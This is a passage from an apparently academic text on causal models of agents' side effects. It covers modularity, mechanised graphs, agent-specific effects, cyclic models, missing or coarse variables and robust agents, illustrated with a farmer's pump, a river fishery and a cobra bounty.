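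Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defend modularity as part of what it means for a system of equations to be causal. In their view, each equation describes a distinct mechanism, and if two mechanisms are distinct, it must be possible in principle to disrupt one without disrupting the other. They use this to argue for the causal Markov condition, under which a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything that is not downstream of it. In a dissertation on agency and causation, Schulz calls this connection between manipulation and the Markov condition "the modularity thesis".

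Nancy Cartwright rejects modularity as a general requirement. One of her examples is a carburettor, in which several causal relationships depend on the shape of the same chamber. An engineer who reshapes the chamber to change one relationship also changes the others. She argues that the relationships are still causal, and that modularity is a property of some systems and not of causation itself.

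Hausman and Woodward can reply that an intervention could set one of the quantities from outside without reshaping the chamber. They can also reply that if one equation could never be changed without changing the other, the two would not describe separate mechanisms. But this second reply makes modularity partly a test of whether someone has written the equations correctly, so it does not guarantee that a particular model passes.

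For predicting side effects, it is enough that the relevant mechanisms stay the same when this agent takes this action. The mechanisms governing a spinning turbine or a warm river usually do. People are harder to model because they may respond differently once they know what someone else plans to do.

### When others know the rule

In the earlier example, the neighbour pumped whenever the farmer did not. The neighbour responded to the act itself, so an ordinary arrow from the farmer's pump to the neighbour's was enough to represent this. Someone who has to respond before the farmer acts can respond only to the farmer's rule.

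Suppose the farmer has no neighbour, and the fishery owner decides at the start of the season whether to keep the fish in a tank. The tank costs the owner 0.1 per day and keeps the fish safe. If the owner knows that the farmer never pumps, the owner leaves the fish in the river. If the owner knows that the farmer always pumps, the owner uses the tank, because the expected loss would otherwise be 0.35 per day.

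| Farmer's known rule | What the farmer does that day | Owner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never pump | leaves the pump off | 0 |
| Never pump | pumps unexpectedly | 0.35 |
| Always pump | pumps | 0.1 |
| Always pump | unexpectedly leaves the pump off | 0.1 |

The same act makes the owner lose 0.35 as a surprise but 0.1 as part of a known rule. Once the fish are in the tank, the owner would be no better off if the farmer left the pump off for a day. The formula of Richens and colleagues, with leaving the pump off as the default action, therefore gives zero harm for every day of the season. Yet the owner loses 0.1 every day because of the rule, and this loss appears only if we compare the rule with another rule.

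Actual causation depends on a similar assumption about other agents. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) treats agents' decisions as interventions and proves that causing an outcome corresponds to having had a strategy to prevent it, provided the other agents act as the causal model prescribes.

In one example, an obstacle detector alerts a driving assistant, which brakes while the human driver is distracted. In the model, the car would have crashed if the detector had been off, because the driver would still have been distracted. That is right if the detector fails without warning, but a driver who knew it was off might have watched the road.

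### Mechanised causal graphs

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) represents both kinds of change in one graph. Every ordinary variable has an additional parent, its *mechanism variable*, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its other causes. For a decision, the mechanism variable is the agent's decision rule. An arrow from one mechanism variable to another means that changing the first changes the second.

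Their simplest example is a mouse that can choose to go left or right on ice. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and with probability 0.9 the cheese is on the right. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

Suppose an experimenter reduces the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1. If the mouse has already settled on going right and does not know about the change, it gets the cheese with probability 0.3. This is a *post-policy* intervention. If the mouse can learn about the change before choosing its rule, as it could over many trials, it goes left and gets the cheese with probability 0.7 again. This is a *pre-policy* intervention, and the mouse's change of rule shows that there is an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule.

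Kenton and colleagues use this kind of adaptation to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A thermostat does not qualify by itself, because it would behave the same way if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together do qualify. Similarly, a learned policy that can no longer change usually does not qualify, but the training process that produced it does.

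Arrows between decision rules can form cycles even when the graph of ordinary variables has none. For example, the neighbour could have the same utility as the farmer with the ford, and each could decide without seeing the other's choice. Pumping would then be worth 0.55 to either of them, and leaving the pump off would be worth 0.65 if the other pumps and 0.3 if not. Each one's best rule therefore depends on the other's, so arrows run in both directions between their decision rules.

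This cycle has two solutions in which exactly one of them pumps, and fish die with probability 0.35 in both. In a third solution, each pumps with probability 5/7, and fish die with probability of about 0.32. The utilities do not determine which solution will occur, so a do-calculation needs an additional assumption about how the two settle on their rules.

Mechanised graphs also restrict Everitt and colleagues' criterion for instrumental control incentives. By that criterion, their proposed recommender, which is rewarded for clicks predicted from a frozen model of the user, has no incentive to change the user's opinions.

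But suppose the designers fit the click predictor to data from past users. If people began to react differently to recommended posts, the predictor would change, and the recommender would adapt its policy. Kenton and colleagues argue that this adaptation can be understood as goal-directed influence on the user. Everitt and colleagues probably meant a different way of predicting clicks, but the ordinary graph is the same for both ways. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the criterion is reliable only when no mechanism except a decision rule has incoming arrows.

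In another of their examples, two agents each make a decision that affects only the other's utility. No path runs from the first agent's decision to its own utility, so the usual criterion rules out any incentive. But if the second agent responds to the first agent's *rule*, the first can still benefit from choosing a particular rule. For example, if a fishery owner paid only farmers known to spare the fish, the farmer would have a reason to adopt a rule of sparing them, even if nothing the farmer did that day affected the payment. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents do not choose rules for this reason, and leave open which kinds of agent would learn to.

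### Effects carried by another agent's response

Sometimes an action matters mainly because of how someone else responds to it. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) consider an AI system that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to a clinician who can override it. Suppose the system recommends treatment C and the patient dies, but the patient would have lived if the system had recommended treatment E. Treatment E may be better than C, or recommending E might have led the clinician to override the system and choose a better treatment.

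If each of them acts only once, Pearl's natural indirect effect can isolate the clinician's response. Over several rounds, the system's later recommendations also depend on what the clinician does, and the clinician responds to those recommendations. Triantafyllou and colleagues use three worlds with the same exogenous variables:

1. In the first world, the system initially recommends E, and both continue by their usual policies. This gives the clinician's responses.
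2. The second world is what actually happened after the system recommended C. This gives the system's later recommendations.
3. The third world starts with C and combines the clinician's responses from the first world with the system's later recommendations from the second.

The *clinician-specific effect* is the probability of survival in the third world minus the probability of survival in the second. The probability in the second world is zero if the patient died.

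An ordinary path-specific effect can use only two worlds, and the obvious ways to use them fail. One way is to keep the system's later recommendations as they were and block the direct influence of the first treatment on the patient's next state. If the clinician ignores the recommendations and takes over only when the patient is in critical condition, the measured effect is always zero, even if E would have changed the patient's condition and therefore the clinician's next decision. Unblocking the direct influence solves this, but the effect can then be positive for a clinician who never overrides anything, because E also acts on the patient directly.

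Agent-specific effects are usually impossible to determine from experiments, because of the recanting witness described by Avin and colleagues. To calculate them, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume *noise monotonicity*, which means that each variable's values can be ordered so that raising its exogenous variable, with its direct causes held fixed, never lowers its value.

The experiments used simulated patients over at most 20 rounds, with eight possible treatments. The system was trained on a simulator that overstated the effectiveness of antibiotics and understated that of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. The clinician's policy came from the accurate simulator, so the clinician and the system sometimes disagreed. A trust parameter determined how often the clinician overrode the system.

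For each level of trust, the researchers took 100 cases in which treatment failed. Across all levels, they found 9,197 single changes of action by either agent that would have given at least an 80% chance of success. With trust at 0.6, which they considered high, nearly 40% of such changes to the system's actions also had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust increased and reached zero when the clinician always accepted the recommendation. The path-specific measure was still positive then, although no overrides could explain it.

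These results show that a large total effect can depend heavily on another agent. The changed treatment might still have had an effect by itself, because, as with the drug and aspirin, the effects along different routes need not add up to the total. The clinician was also simulated, and the researchers did not know the true causal model of the sepsis simulator. Five other randomly chosen sets of orderings gave similar patterns, but in a separate test with a known model, the wrong ordering could make the estimates much less accurate.

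### Checking an action against the assumptions

Several observations would show that an action does not behave as the intervention in the model, but they can only reveal problems with measured variables.

- **The action depends on its circumstances.** If days with pumping are drier than days without, the farmer's decisions are not independent of the weather.
- **Something changes while the target stays fixed.** The farmer could disconnect the pump and use the switch anyway. If the aerator stops or more fish die, the action has a second target.
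- **The same direct causes have different results.** Suppose the model gives river level and heat as the only causes of fish deaths. If a low river on a hot day is deadlier when the farmer's pump lowered it than when the neighbour's did, the farmer's action has another route to the fish or has changed how they respond.
- **Announcing the rule makes a difference.** Farmers could pump unexpectedly on randomly chosen days in some districts and announce a rule of constant pumping in others. If fish die on 35% of the unexpected pumping days but never under the announced rule, someone is responding to the rule and not just to the pump.

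## Whether the graph can be acyclic

In the river model, every influence runs one way. The pump lowers the river and a low river kills fish, but the fish have no effect on the river or the pump. But many real influences run in a circle. More algae grow in a low, slow river, dead algae release nutrients into the water, and the nutrients feed more algae. A graph of that river has a cycle, so we can no longer compute the variables one at a time, each after its causes.

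### What an acyclic graph guarantees

All the earlier calculations relied on two facts about acyclic models, both of which have short proofs. Every intervention has exactly one result for each setting of the outside factors, and an action can change only its descendants.

The variables in a finite acyclic graph can always be listed so that each one comes after its direct causes. At least one variable has no direct causes in the graph, because otherwise you could follow arrows backwards until you returned to a variable you had already visited, which would be a cycle. That variable goes first in the list. Removing it leaves a smaller acyclic graph, and repeating the step gives the rest of the order.

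Once the exogenous variables are set, the function for the first variable on the list takes no other input, so that variable has one value. If every variable before V has one value, then all of V's direct causes do, so V's function returns one value. Continuing down the list gives each variable exactly one value. An intervention can remove arrows but not add them, so the graph stays acyclic and the same argument applies.

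To prove the second fact, we compare do(A=a) with do(A=a₀) while the exogenous variables stay the same. We go down the list again, considering only variables that are neither A nor downstream of A. The direct causes of such a variable cannot include A or anything downstream of A, because the variable would then be downstream of A too. These causes come earlier on the list, so we have already shown that they have the same values in both cases. The variable's function is also the same, so its value is too.

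*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) proves the first fact in a more general setting and extends it to counterfactuals. All four definitions of a side effect depend on the first fact, because they compare what happens under different actions. The second fact means that a list of the action's descendants includes every possible side effect.

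### A loop of two variables

Let X be the amount of algae and Y the amount of nutrients, both measured from their usual levels, so that either can be negative. Let A be the amount of extra pumping, and suppose that

X = 0.5Y + A and Y = 0.5X.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives X = 0.25X + A, so X = 4A/3 and Y = 2A/3. One unit of extra pumping raises the nutrients by 2/3.

A modeller who wants an acyclic graph could drop the arrow from Y to X. Then X = A and Y = A/2, which understates the side effect by a quarter. The full effect on Y is (1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …)A = 2A/3, and the acyclic graph leaves out every term after the first, each of which comes from another trip round the loop. Dropping the arrow from X to Y instead would be worse, because pumping would then have no effect on the nutrients.

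More generally, if X = bY + A and Y = cX, then Y = cA/(1 − bc), whereas without the return arrow Y = cA. A loop can also dampen an effect. If nutrients reduced algae, with b = −0.5 and c = 0.5, the true effect of A on Y would be 0.4 per unit, and the acyclic model would overestimate it as 0.5.

Solving the equations can give a badly wrong answer. If both coefficients are 2, then X = 4X + A, so X = −A/3 and Y = −2A/3, which would mean that extra pumping cleans the river. To see what would happen, suppose that each day's algae depend on the previous day's nutrients and that both start at their usual levels. The table gives the nutrients when the farmer pumps one extra unit every day.

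| | Both coefficients 0.5 | Both 1 | Both 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Day 2 | 0.625 | 2 | 10 |
| Day 3 | 0.656 | 3 | 42 |
| Day 10 | 0.667 | 10 | 699,050 |
| Solution of the equations | 2/3 | none | −2/3 |

With coefficients of 2, the river would stay at the solution if it started exactly there, but from the usual levels it moves away faster and faster. With coefficients of 1, the equations reduce to X = X + A, which has no solution unless A is 0. If A is 0, any amount of algae is a solution, provided the nutrients match it.

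A linear loop therefore has exactly one solution unless bc = 1, but the process settles there only if bc lies between −1 and 1. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) gives the general condition for a single solution. If M is the matrix of coefficients in a set of linear equations, I − M must be invertible.

The loop matters less if an action holds a variable at a fixed level. If someone keeps the algae one unit above their usual level, adding or removing some as needed, the nutrients rise by 1/2, as in the acyclic model. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains that fixing a variable inside a loop breaks the return path through that variable's own function. Extra pumping, by contrast, only adds to the algae, which still respond to the nutrients. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (Saha, Rathore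 and Garain, 2025) calls this kind of change a shift.

Feedback also distorts estimates of the coefficients made from records. Suppose pumping stays constant, but independent outside factors of equal size disturb the algae and the nutrients. If both coefficients are 0.5, days with one extra unit of algae have on average 0.8 extra units of nutrients. The effect of the algae on the nutrients is only 0.5 per unit, but the average difference is larger because nutrients also increase the algae.

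### A copy of each variable for every time step

The main defence of acyclic models is that influences take time. Algae on Monday affect nutrients later that day, and those nutrients affect algae on Tuesday. If each variable has a separate copy for every time step, the loop becomes a chain that runs forward in time. This *unrolled* graph is acyclic, so both proofs apply. The table above came from an unrolled model, and the research on impact penalties also used unrolled models.

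Kalinin (2026) argues in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* that when every influence in a physical system takes time to arrive, a loop among variables at a single instant appears only because the model leaves out time. Kalinin limits this claim to such systems and accepts cyclic models as coarser descriptions. Bongers and colleagues agree that the processes underneath their cyclic models are acyclic over time, so the disagreement is mostly about which description is more useful.

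Unrolling can also separate actions that would be the same in a model without time. Suppose the farmer pumps one extra unit on day 1 only. The side effect on the nutrients can fade, last or grow, depending on the coefficients. With coefficients of 0.5, the nutrients are 0.5 above their usual level on day 1 and 0.125 above it on day 2, and they keep falling toward normal. With coefficients of 1, they stay 1 above their usual level permanently. With coefficients of 2, they are 2 above it on day 1, 8 on day 2 and 32 on day 3.

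One drawback of unrolling is the number of variables. Daily copies for a year turn two variables into 730, and the modeller also has to know the starting levels and whether the functions change with the seasons. *Causal Modeling of Dynamical Systems* (2018) points out that a model of the whole process is often difficult to infer from data, and that a model of the system's resting state is more compact.

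The model also covers a limited number of time steps, so it can't show any side effect that occurs after the last one. Suppose each day of pumping lowers the groundwater by 1 centimetre, and a neighbour's well runs dry once the groundwater has fallen by 60 centimetres. A 30-day model shows no effect on whether the well has water, but a 90-day model does. If the 30-day model included the groundwater, a penalty on every change would still apply to the 30-centimetre fall, but there would be no side effect under a definition based on harm to the neighbour. An inaction rollout has the same weakness if the agent simulates too few steps.

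Finally, data may be too coarse to separate the steps of the loop. Suppose the loop takes a day but the district records only monthly averages. Algae and nutrients settle within the first few days of each month, so both depend almost entirely on that month's pumping. Once a forecast of this month's nutrients includes this month's pumping, adding last month's algae barely improves it. An analyst who allows arrows only from one month to the next might therefore wrongly conclude that algae do not affect nutrients. Saha and colleagues consider a cyclic model without time appropriate when measurements are further apart than the fastest loop, or when the question is only about the state in which the system settles.

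### Models that keep the loop

A cyclic structural causal model has the same parts as an acyclic one, but a solution is any set of values that satisfies all the equations at once. Bongers and colleagues show the many problems that can arise when there is no order in which to solve the equations one at a time.

A model can have exactly one solution until someone intervenes. Suppose snails eat more algae when nutrients are high, and that this exactly cancels the effect of the nutrients:

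X = Y + Z + A, Y = X and Z = −Y,

where Z is the effect of the snails on the algae. The only solution has X = A. If someone removes the snails, which sets Z to 0, only the loop with both coefficients equal to 1 remains. It has no solution unless A is 0. An example in the 2021 paper fails in the same way.

Leaving out a variable can also cause trouble. In an acyclic model, a modeller can remove an intermediate variable by substituting its function wherever it appears. Now consider a water tank at rest, with the equation

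level = level + inflow − outflow.

The full model has no solution unless the inflow equals the outflow. If the modeller leaves out the level, the rest of the model allows an inflow of 2 and an outflow of 1, even though the full model has no solution for those values. Bongers and colleagues prove, for an example of this form, that no structural model of the remaining variables gives the right result for every intervention.

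In a model with cycles, an action can change a variable that isn't downstream of it, and this is the failure that matters most for side effects. In one contrived example, the equation for x₃ is x₃ = x₃, which any value satisfies. The equation for x₂ has a solution only if x₃ equals x₁, and x₄ is a copy of x₃. Setting x₁ to 5 therefore makes x₄ equal to 5, although no path of arrows leads from x₁ to x₄. Someone who looked for side effects only among the descendants of x₁ would miss this change.

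*Simple* models avoid these failures. A model is simple if, for any group of its variables, fixing all the others leaves exactly one solution for the group. Every acyclic model is simple. The algae loop with coefficients of 0.5 is also simple, because each variable has one value when the other is fixed and the two equations together have one solution. The loop with coefficients of 1 and the model with the snails are not simple.

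Bongers and colleagues prove that every intervention and every counterfactual in a simple model has a single, well-defined probability distribution. A modeller can leave out any variable and still have a simple model. If setting one variable changes the distribution of another, the graph must have a path from the first to the second, so the first variable's descendants again include every possible side effect. However, the usual rule for reading independence from a graph does not always hold. It still works for models with discrete variables and for most linear ones, but in general a weaker rule, called σ-separation, replaces it.

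However, simplicity ensures only that the equations have a solution, not that the river will ever reach it. The algae loop with coefficients of 2 is also simple, and the only solution to its equations has the wrong sign.

Saha and colleagues use a stronger condition, that the functions form a *contraction*. Applying all the functions once to any two states must bring the states closer together by at least a fixed proportion. They prove that such a model is simple, and by a standard theorem, applying the functions repeatedly leads to the solution from any starting point. The condition holds for coefficients of 0.5 but not for coefficients of 2. It is sufficient but not necessary. A loop with coefficients of 2 and 0.25 fails it but still settles, because their product is 0.5.

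They also prove that counterfactuals remain well defined if an action adds a constant to some of the functions or multiplies them by factors between −1 and 1. Larger factors can leave the equations without a solution, as would happen if an action doubled both responses in the algae loop, raising the coefficients from 0.5 to 1.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) connects cyclic models with unrolled ones for linear processes whose outside factors stay the same at every step. If the process is a contraction, a cyclic model of its resting states and the acyclic model over time give exactly the same effects of interventions on those states. For the algae loop with coefficients of 0.5, both models give 2/3.

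### Systems at rest

A model of a system's resting state leaves out how the system gets there. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013) shows how structural equations can describe the resting states of a continuously changing system, and that different processes can have the same structural equations. For example, one river might recover from pumping in an hour and another in a month. A model of their resting states would be the same for both, even if the fish survived only in the river that recovered in an hour.

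Some systems never come to rest. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (2016) states that assuming a single resting state can be a bad approximation, and extends structural models to systems without one. Kalinin notes that in a system that keeps cycling, the effect of a disturbance depends on when in the cycle it happens.

Even when a system settles, a structural causal model may be unable to represent the state it settles into. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) proves this for a common chemical reaction. An enzyme binds to a substance called the substrate to form a complex, which then breaks up into a product and the free enzyme. Substrate flows in at a constant rate and product flows out. The reaction neither creates nor destroys enzyme, so the total of free and bound enzyme always equals the amount at the start.

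The total amount of enzyme at the start has a lasting effect. With the reaction rates from the paper's simulation, the substrate settles at 0.8 if that total is 1 unit, but at about 0.31 if it is 2.

The proof considers experiments that hold three of the four substances fixed. The fourth then settles at a level that depends only on the other three, which determines its structural function. None of the four resulting functions includes the starting amounts. Together, the functions have many solutions, and they don't determine which one the reaction will reach. So no structural model of these four substances can give the right resting state both in those experiments and without intervention. Any such model would omit a side effect of adding enzyme at the start.

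Blom and colleagues propose *causal constraints models* instead. Each constraint is an equation together with the interventions under which it still holds. For example, the total amount of enzyme stays constant unless someone sets the level of free or bound enzyme. These models can fully represent the resting states and show when there are none. The reaction never settles, for instance, if someone holds the complex at any level except one. However, Blom and colleagues did not give these models a graph, so one can't simply follow arrows to find possible side effects.

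Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, offers a compromise that keeps a graph but gives each equation its own node, separate from the variables. The main example is a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain. At rest, three equations hold:

- outflow = inflow;
- outflow = drain area × √pressure;
- pressure = gravity × depth.

These can be solved in order, from outflow to pressure to depth, so an acyclic graph with nothing downstream of depth seems to fit. Suppose the inflow is 2 and, in suitable units, the drain area and gravity are both 1. The water then settles at a depth of 4, with a pressure of 4 at the drain. Mooij describes three ways to set the depth to a chosen value, which is 1 in this example.

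| How someone sets the depth to 1 | Outflow through the drain | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the side down to that height, so that water spills over | 1 | 1 |
| Disable the drain and reroute the inflow to the outflow | 2 | 1 |
| Seal the full tub at that height | 2 | 4 |

The acyclic model is right only for the sealed tub, where nothing else changes. Cutting the side halves the outflow and reduces the pressure, and neither side effect appears in the graph. This makes do(depth = 1) ambiguous. Mooij's notation removes the ambiguity by specifying which equation the intervention replaces. The same ambiguity could arise with the river, because the district might keep the water high by releasing more from the reservoir or by building a weir downstream, and these would affect the flow differently.

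An acyclic model over time would also distinguish the three procedures by showing how each one changes the flow of water from moment to moment. Kalinin reports that Pearl replied similarly to critics who raised the example of supply and demand. Pearl argued that such balances need no new kind of model, because one can describe the mechanisms at a deeper level. Kalinin takes this deeper level to be the process over time, and treats the resting state as a summary of it.

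### When an acyclic model is enough

Leaving out the return arrow causes little error if the feedback is weak. Without the arrow, the estimated effect on the nutrients is 1 − bc times the true one, so if b and c were both 0.1, the estimate would be only 1% too low. The arrow also makes no difference over a period too short for the loop to complete. On day 1 of the earlier table, the nutrients rise by 0.5 with or without it. If the action holds a variable in the loop at a fixed level, the acyclic model also gives the right effect on the nutrients.

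Another option is to treat the loop as one node. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) recommends this when the loop is irrelevant to identifying the effect in question, but warns that it may not help otherwise. If algae and nutrients together affect the fish, a graph with a single node for both can still represent the total effect of pumping on the fish. It cannot show how much of that effect goes through each of them, which a path-specific objective might need.

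*Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles* (Madaleno, Pereira and Markham, 2026) shows that such a summary can sometimes be learned from observations alone. For linear models whose outside factors do not follow a bell curve, several models can fit the same data, but they differ only inside their loops and share the same acyclic graph of the groups. Independence tests can also fail to distinguish some feedback structures, as *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* notes, so finding out what happens inside a loop will often take an experiment.

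The most direct experiment is to intervene on each variable separately. Researchers could add nutrients to some stretches of the river and algae to others. If the nutrients change the algae and the algae change the nutrients, no acyclic graph with one copy of each variable is correct, because two variables in an acyclic graph cannot affect each other. The modeller then has to unroll the graph over time, use a cyclic model or treat the pair as one node.

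To choose among these, the researchers could disturb the river once and measure it at intervals shorter than the loop takes to complete. If the disturbance fades quickly, a model of the resting state may be enough. If it grows, the solution of the equations is irrelevant, and only a model over time will give the size of the side effect. The researchers should also repeat this from several starting levels. If the river settles at different levels, a structural model of the resting state may not represent it, as with the enzyme.

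For an unrolled model, the modeller can extend the horizon and check whether new side effects appear. If they do, the old horizon was too short, but it may have been too short even if none appear. For example, extending the groundwater model from 20 days to 40 would miss a well that runs dry on day 60.

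## Variables the model leaves out and graphs that must be learned

Running the groundwater model for 90 days shows the neighbour's well going dry only if the model has a variable for the well. Similarly, if we delete D, the variable for the fish, from the river model, pumping still raises the crop's chance of growing by 0.7 and still lowers the river on 70% of days. Both figures are correct, and no measurement of the rain, the crop or the river would show that anything is missing. All four definitions of a side effect would also miss the fish, because they cover only variables in the model.

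Deleting the river level from the model does less damage. The function for the fish becomes D = A × (1 − R) × H, and the total effect of pumping on the fish is still 0.35. But the farmer can no longer use the model to work out what would happen if the district released water from the reservoir.

A missing variable is easier to notice when it affects something the modeller measures, as it did for the governor who paid for dead cobras.

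### The governor's missing variable

Halpern and colleagues use the cobra story to study how an agent revises its beliefs about causes. The agent assigns a probability to each of several acyclic models. In every period, the outside factors take new values, and the agent acts and observes some of the variables. It then discards any model that could not have produced the observation, and raises or lowers the probability of each remaining model according to how likely the observation was under that model.

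When an observation is impossible under every model the agent believed in, the agent switches to a fallback set of beliefs. Whoever models the agent specifies these beliefs in advance, but the agent does not expect to need them.

In the true model of the cobra bounty, each of the first three variables below is either 0 or 1:

- the governor sets the bounty;
- hunting = bounty;
- breeding = bounty;
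- snakes = 1 − hunting + 2 × breeding;
- utility = −2 × snakes − bounty × hunting.

The governor's own model has no breeding, so the number of snakes is just 1 − hunting.

| | With the bounty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Snakes, governor's model | 0 | 1 |
| Utility, governor's model | −1 | −2 |
| Snakes, true model | 2 | 1 |
| Utility, true model | −5 | −2 |

The governor is certain of his model, so he introduces the bounty, expecting a utility of −1 instead of −2, but he gets −5. His model gave this result a probability of zero, so he switches to his fallback belief, which is the true model, and withdraws the bounty.

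The fallback is correct by assumption in this example, but the governor could not have inferred the breeding from the observation alone. If he saw only the hunting and the number of snakes, a model in which hunters bring live cobras in from the countryside would fit just as well. He should end the bounty under either explanation, but whether other remedies would work depends on which one is true. Keeping the bounty and preventing the breeding would give him the −1 he had hoped for in the true model, but a ban on breeding would achieve nothing if the snakes came from the countryside.

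The model also makes recovery too easy because each period starts afresh. Ending the bounty immediately brings the number of snakes back to 1, although snakes that had already escaped would still be in the city.

### When nothing contradicts the model

In another example from Halpern and colleagues, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun would not rise without it. They expect a utility of 9 with the ritual and 0 without it. The sun rises after every ritual, as it would under both their model and the true one, so they never learn that they are wrong. They could distinguish the models only by skipping the ritual one morning, and they have no reason to skip it, given their beliefs. This is a *steady state*, in which the agent's action is best according to its beliefs and the results do not change those beliefs.

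The governor discovered his mistake because he happened to choose the action on which the two models disagreed, and because he could see the extra snakes. For a side effect, these conditions can both fail. Suppose the farmer's model leaves out fish and he checks only the crop. Every harvest fits the model, so the farmer is in a steady state while fish die on 35% of days. A false belief that a side effect exists can last just as long. A farmer who wrongly thinks that pumping poisons the well will never pump, and so will never find out that the well is safe.

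If there is no randomness and the agent's system of beliefs includes the true model, the agent always reaches a steady state, because every change of belief rules out at least one of a finite number of models. With randomness, it may never settle. Suppose an agent can go left or right and believes that one direction succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but does not know which is which. In fact, both succeed 50% of the time. If it keeps going right, the results will eventually convince it that left is better. After enough tries going left, it will conclude that right is better, so it keeps switching forever. Any single success or failure is possible under both models, so the agent never turns to its fallback beliefs. The whole record could show that both models are wrong, but the agent only compares them with each other.

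Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent that knows its models may be incomplete. For each action a, it has a probability ξ(a) of observing something that none of its models can explain, and it assigns a value v* to such a discovery. It values the action at

ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (the value expected under its models).

Suppose the governor had reasoned this way, looking only one period ahead, with v* = −5 and no chance of a surprise if he did nothing. If the bounty had a 30% chance of causing a surprise, its expected value would have been 0.3 × (−5) + 0.7 × (−1) = −2.2, which is worse than doing nothing. Any probability above 25% would have stopped him.

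In the paper, discovery mainly attracts the agent, so it tries unfamiliar actions when the familiar ones are poor. An agent meant to avoid unknown side effects would need a low v*. In both cases, someone has to choose ξ and v* for events nobody has thought of, and the formula doesn't specify how.

### Variables that are too coarse

A model can cover the right part of the world in too little detail. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, warn against replacing several variables with their sum if different combinations of values with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

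Suppose the river has two branches and fish live only in the eastern one. The farmer can pump from either branch, and pumping on a dry day lowers only the branch used. The district's model has a single variable for the number of low branches. In the past, farmers pumped from each branch equally often, so when one branch was low on a hot day, fish died half the time.

| Where the farmer pumps | Low branches on a dry day | Probability that fish die | District's estimate |
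|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern branch | 1 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| Western branch | 1 | 0 | 0.175 |

Moving the pump to the western branch would save all the fish, but the district's model predicts that it would make no difference. The model's estimate is correct as an average over past pumping, so more records of the same kind would not fix this error.

Whether a variable is too coarse depends on the available actions. If the only pump drew equally from both branches, either none or both would be low, and the number of low branches would predict the fish deaths as well as separate measurements. Beckers and Halpern give the example of an election with 99 voters in three groups and a campaign that can air two advertisements. Members of a group respond to them in the same way, so a model with one vote total per group correctly predicts the advertisements' effects. But the model has no intervention that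 corresponds to changing a single person's vote. A coarse model that has worked for every action so far can therefore fail when an agent finds a new action.

The basic test of whether a coarse model is faithful to a detailed one is called an *exact transformation*. You intervene in the detailed model and summarise the result in coarse variables, then translate the same intervention into coarse terms and run the coarse model. Both results must have the same probabilities for every intervention on an agreed list. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes this as perhaps the weakest notion of abstraction in the literature.

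The test is weak enough to let an arrow disappear. Beckers and Halpern give an example with two variables, which we can call the river level and fish deaths on hot days. In one model, a low river kills the fish. In the other, the two variables have no causal connection. If the first model's list contains only interventions on the river, and the second's contains only interventions that set both variables to matching values, each model passes the test as a summary of the other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives another case in which a coarse model passes despite losing a causal relationship.

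Beckers and Halpern therefore propose stricter definitions. In the strictest, *constructive abstraction*, each coarse variable summarises a separate group of detailed variables, and this grouping determines how interventions translate. The modeller may also drop some variables, but the definition limits which ones.

Under the strictest of these tests, the modeller cannot keep the fish in the river model and drop the river level. Holding the river high affects the fish differently from holding it low, but a model without the river would treat both as no intervention and so predict the same result for both. The modeller can drop the fish, because setting the fish to any value changes nothing else in the model. So even this test protects a variable only if it affects something the modeller has kept. Many side effects are at the end of a causal path, like the fish, so a faithful summary can leave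 them out.

### What a robust agent has to know

A capable agent may learn the variables that matter even if its designers cannot list them all. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a theorem that seems to support this. They consider an agent that makes one decision to maximise a utility. Someone then intervenes on the environment's variables and tells the agent what has changed, but the agent cannot retrain. If the agent still makes the best decision after every such change, including random mixtures of changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of the environment. The theorem holds for almost all models, and the only exceptions have finely tuned probabilities.

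Decisions can reveal a probability. For example, if an agent wins 1 for correctly guessing whether it will rain, and the probability of rain is 0.3, the agent bets on dry weather.

 

Now suppose a machine makes it rain with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone, so the probability of rain rises from 0.3 to q + (1 − q) × 0.3. The agent switches its bet when this passes one half, at q = 2/7. An observer who sees where the switch happens can calculate the original probability of 0.3. The proof uses many such switching points to recover the whole model, including the arrows between variables that the agent never observes.

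The theorem covers only the causes of the agent's utility, which is an important restriction for side effects. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains that to keep its utility high when things change, an agent has to know how the direct causes of its utility work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on upstream. On the plain river, these causes include the crop, the pump and the rain, but not the heat, the river level or the fish. The farmer's best decisions are the same whether the fish are delicate or hardy, so a farmer could adapt perfectly to every change without knowing anything about the fish.

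With the ford, the river level does affect the farmer's utility, so the theorem covers it. Intentions and control incentives also required a path from the variable to the agent's utility. The guarantee therefore covers the agent's possible means and ends, but not by-products. A designer could extend it to the fish by adding the fishery owner's losses to the farmer's utility, but only after recognizing that the fish might be affected.

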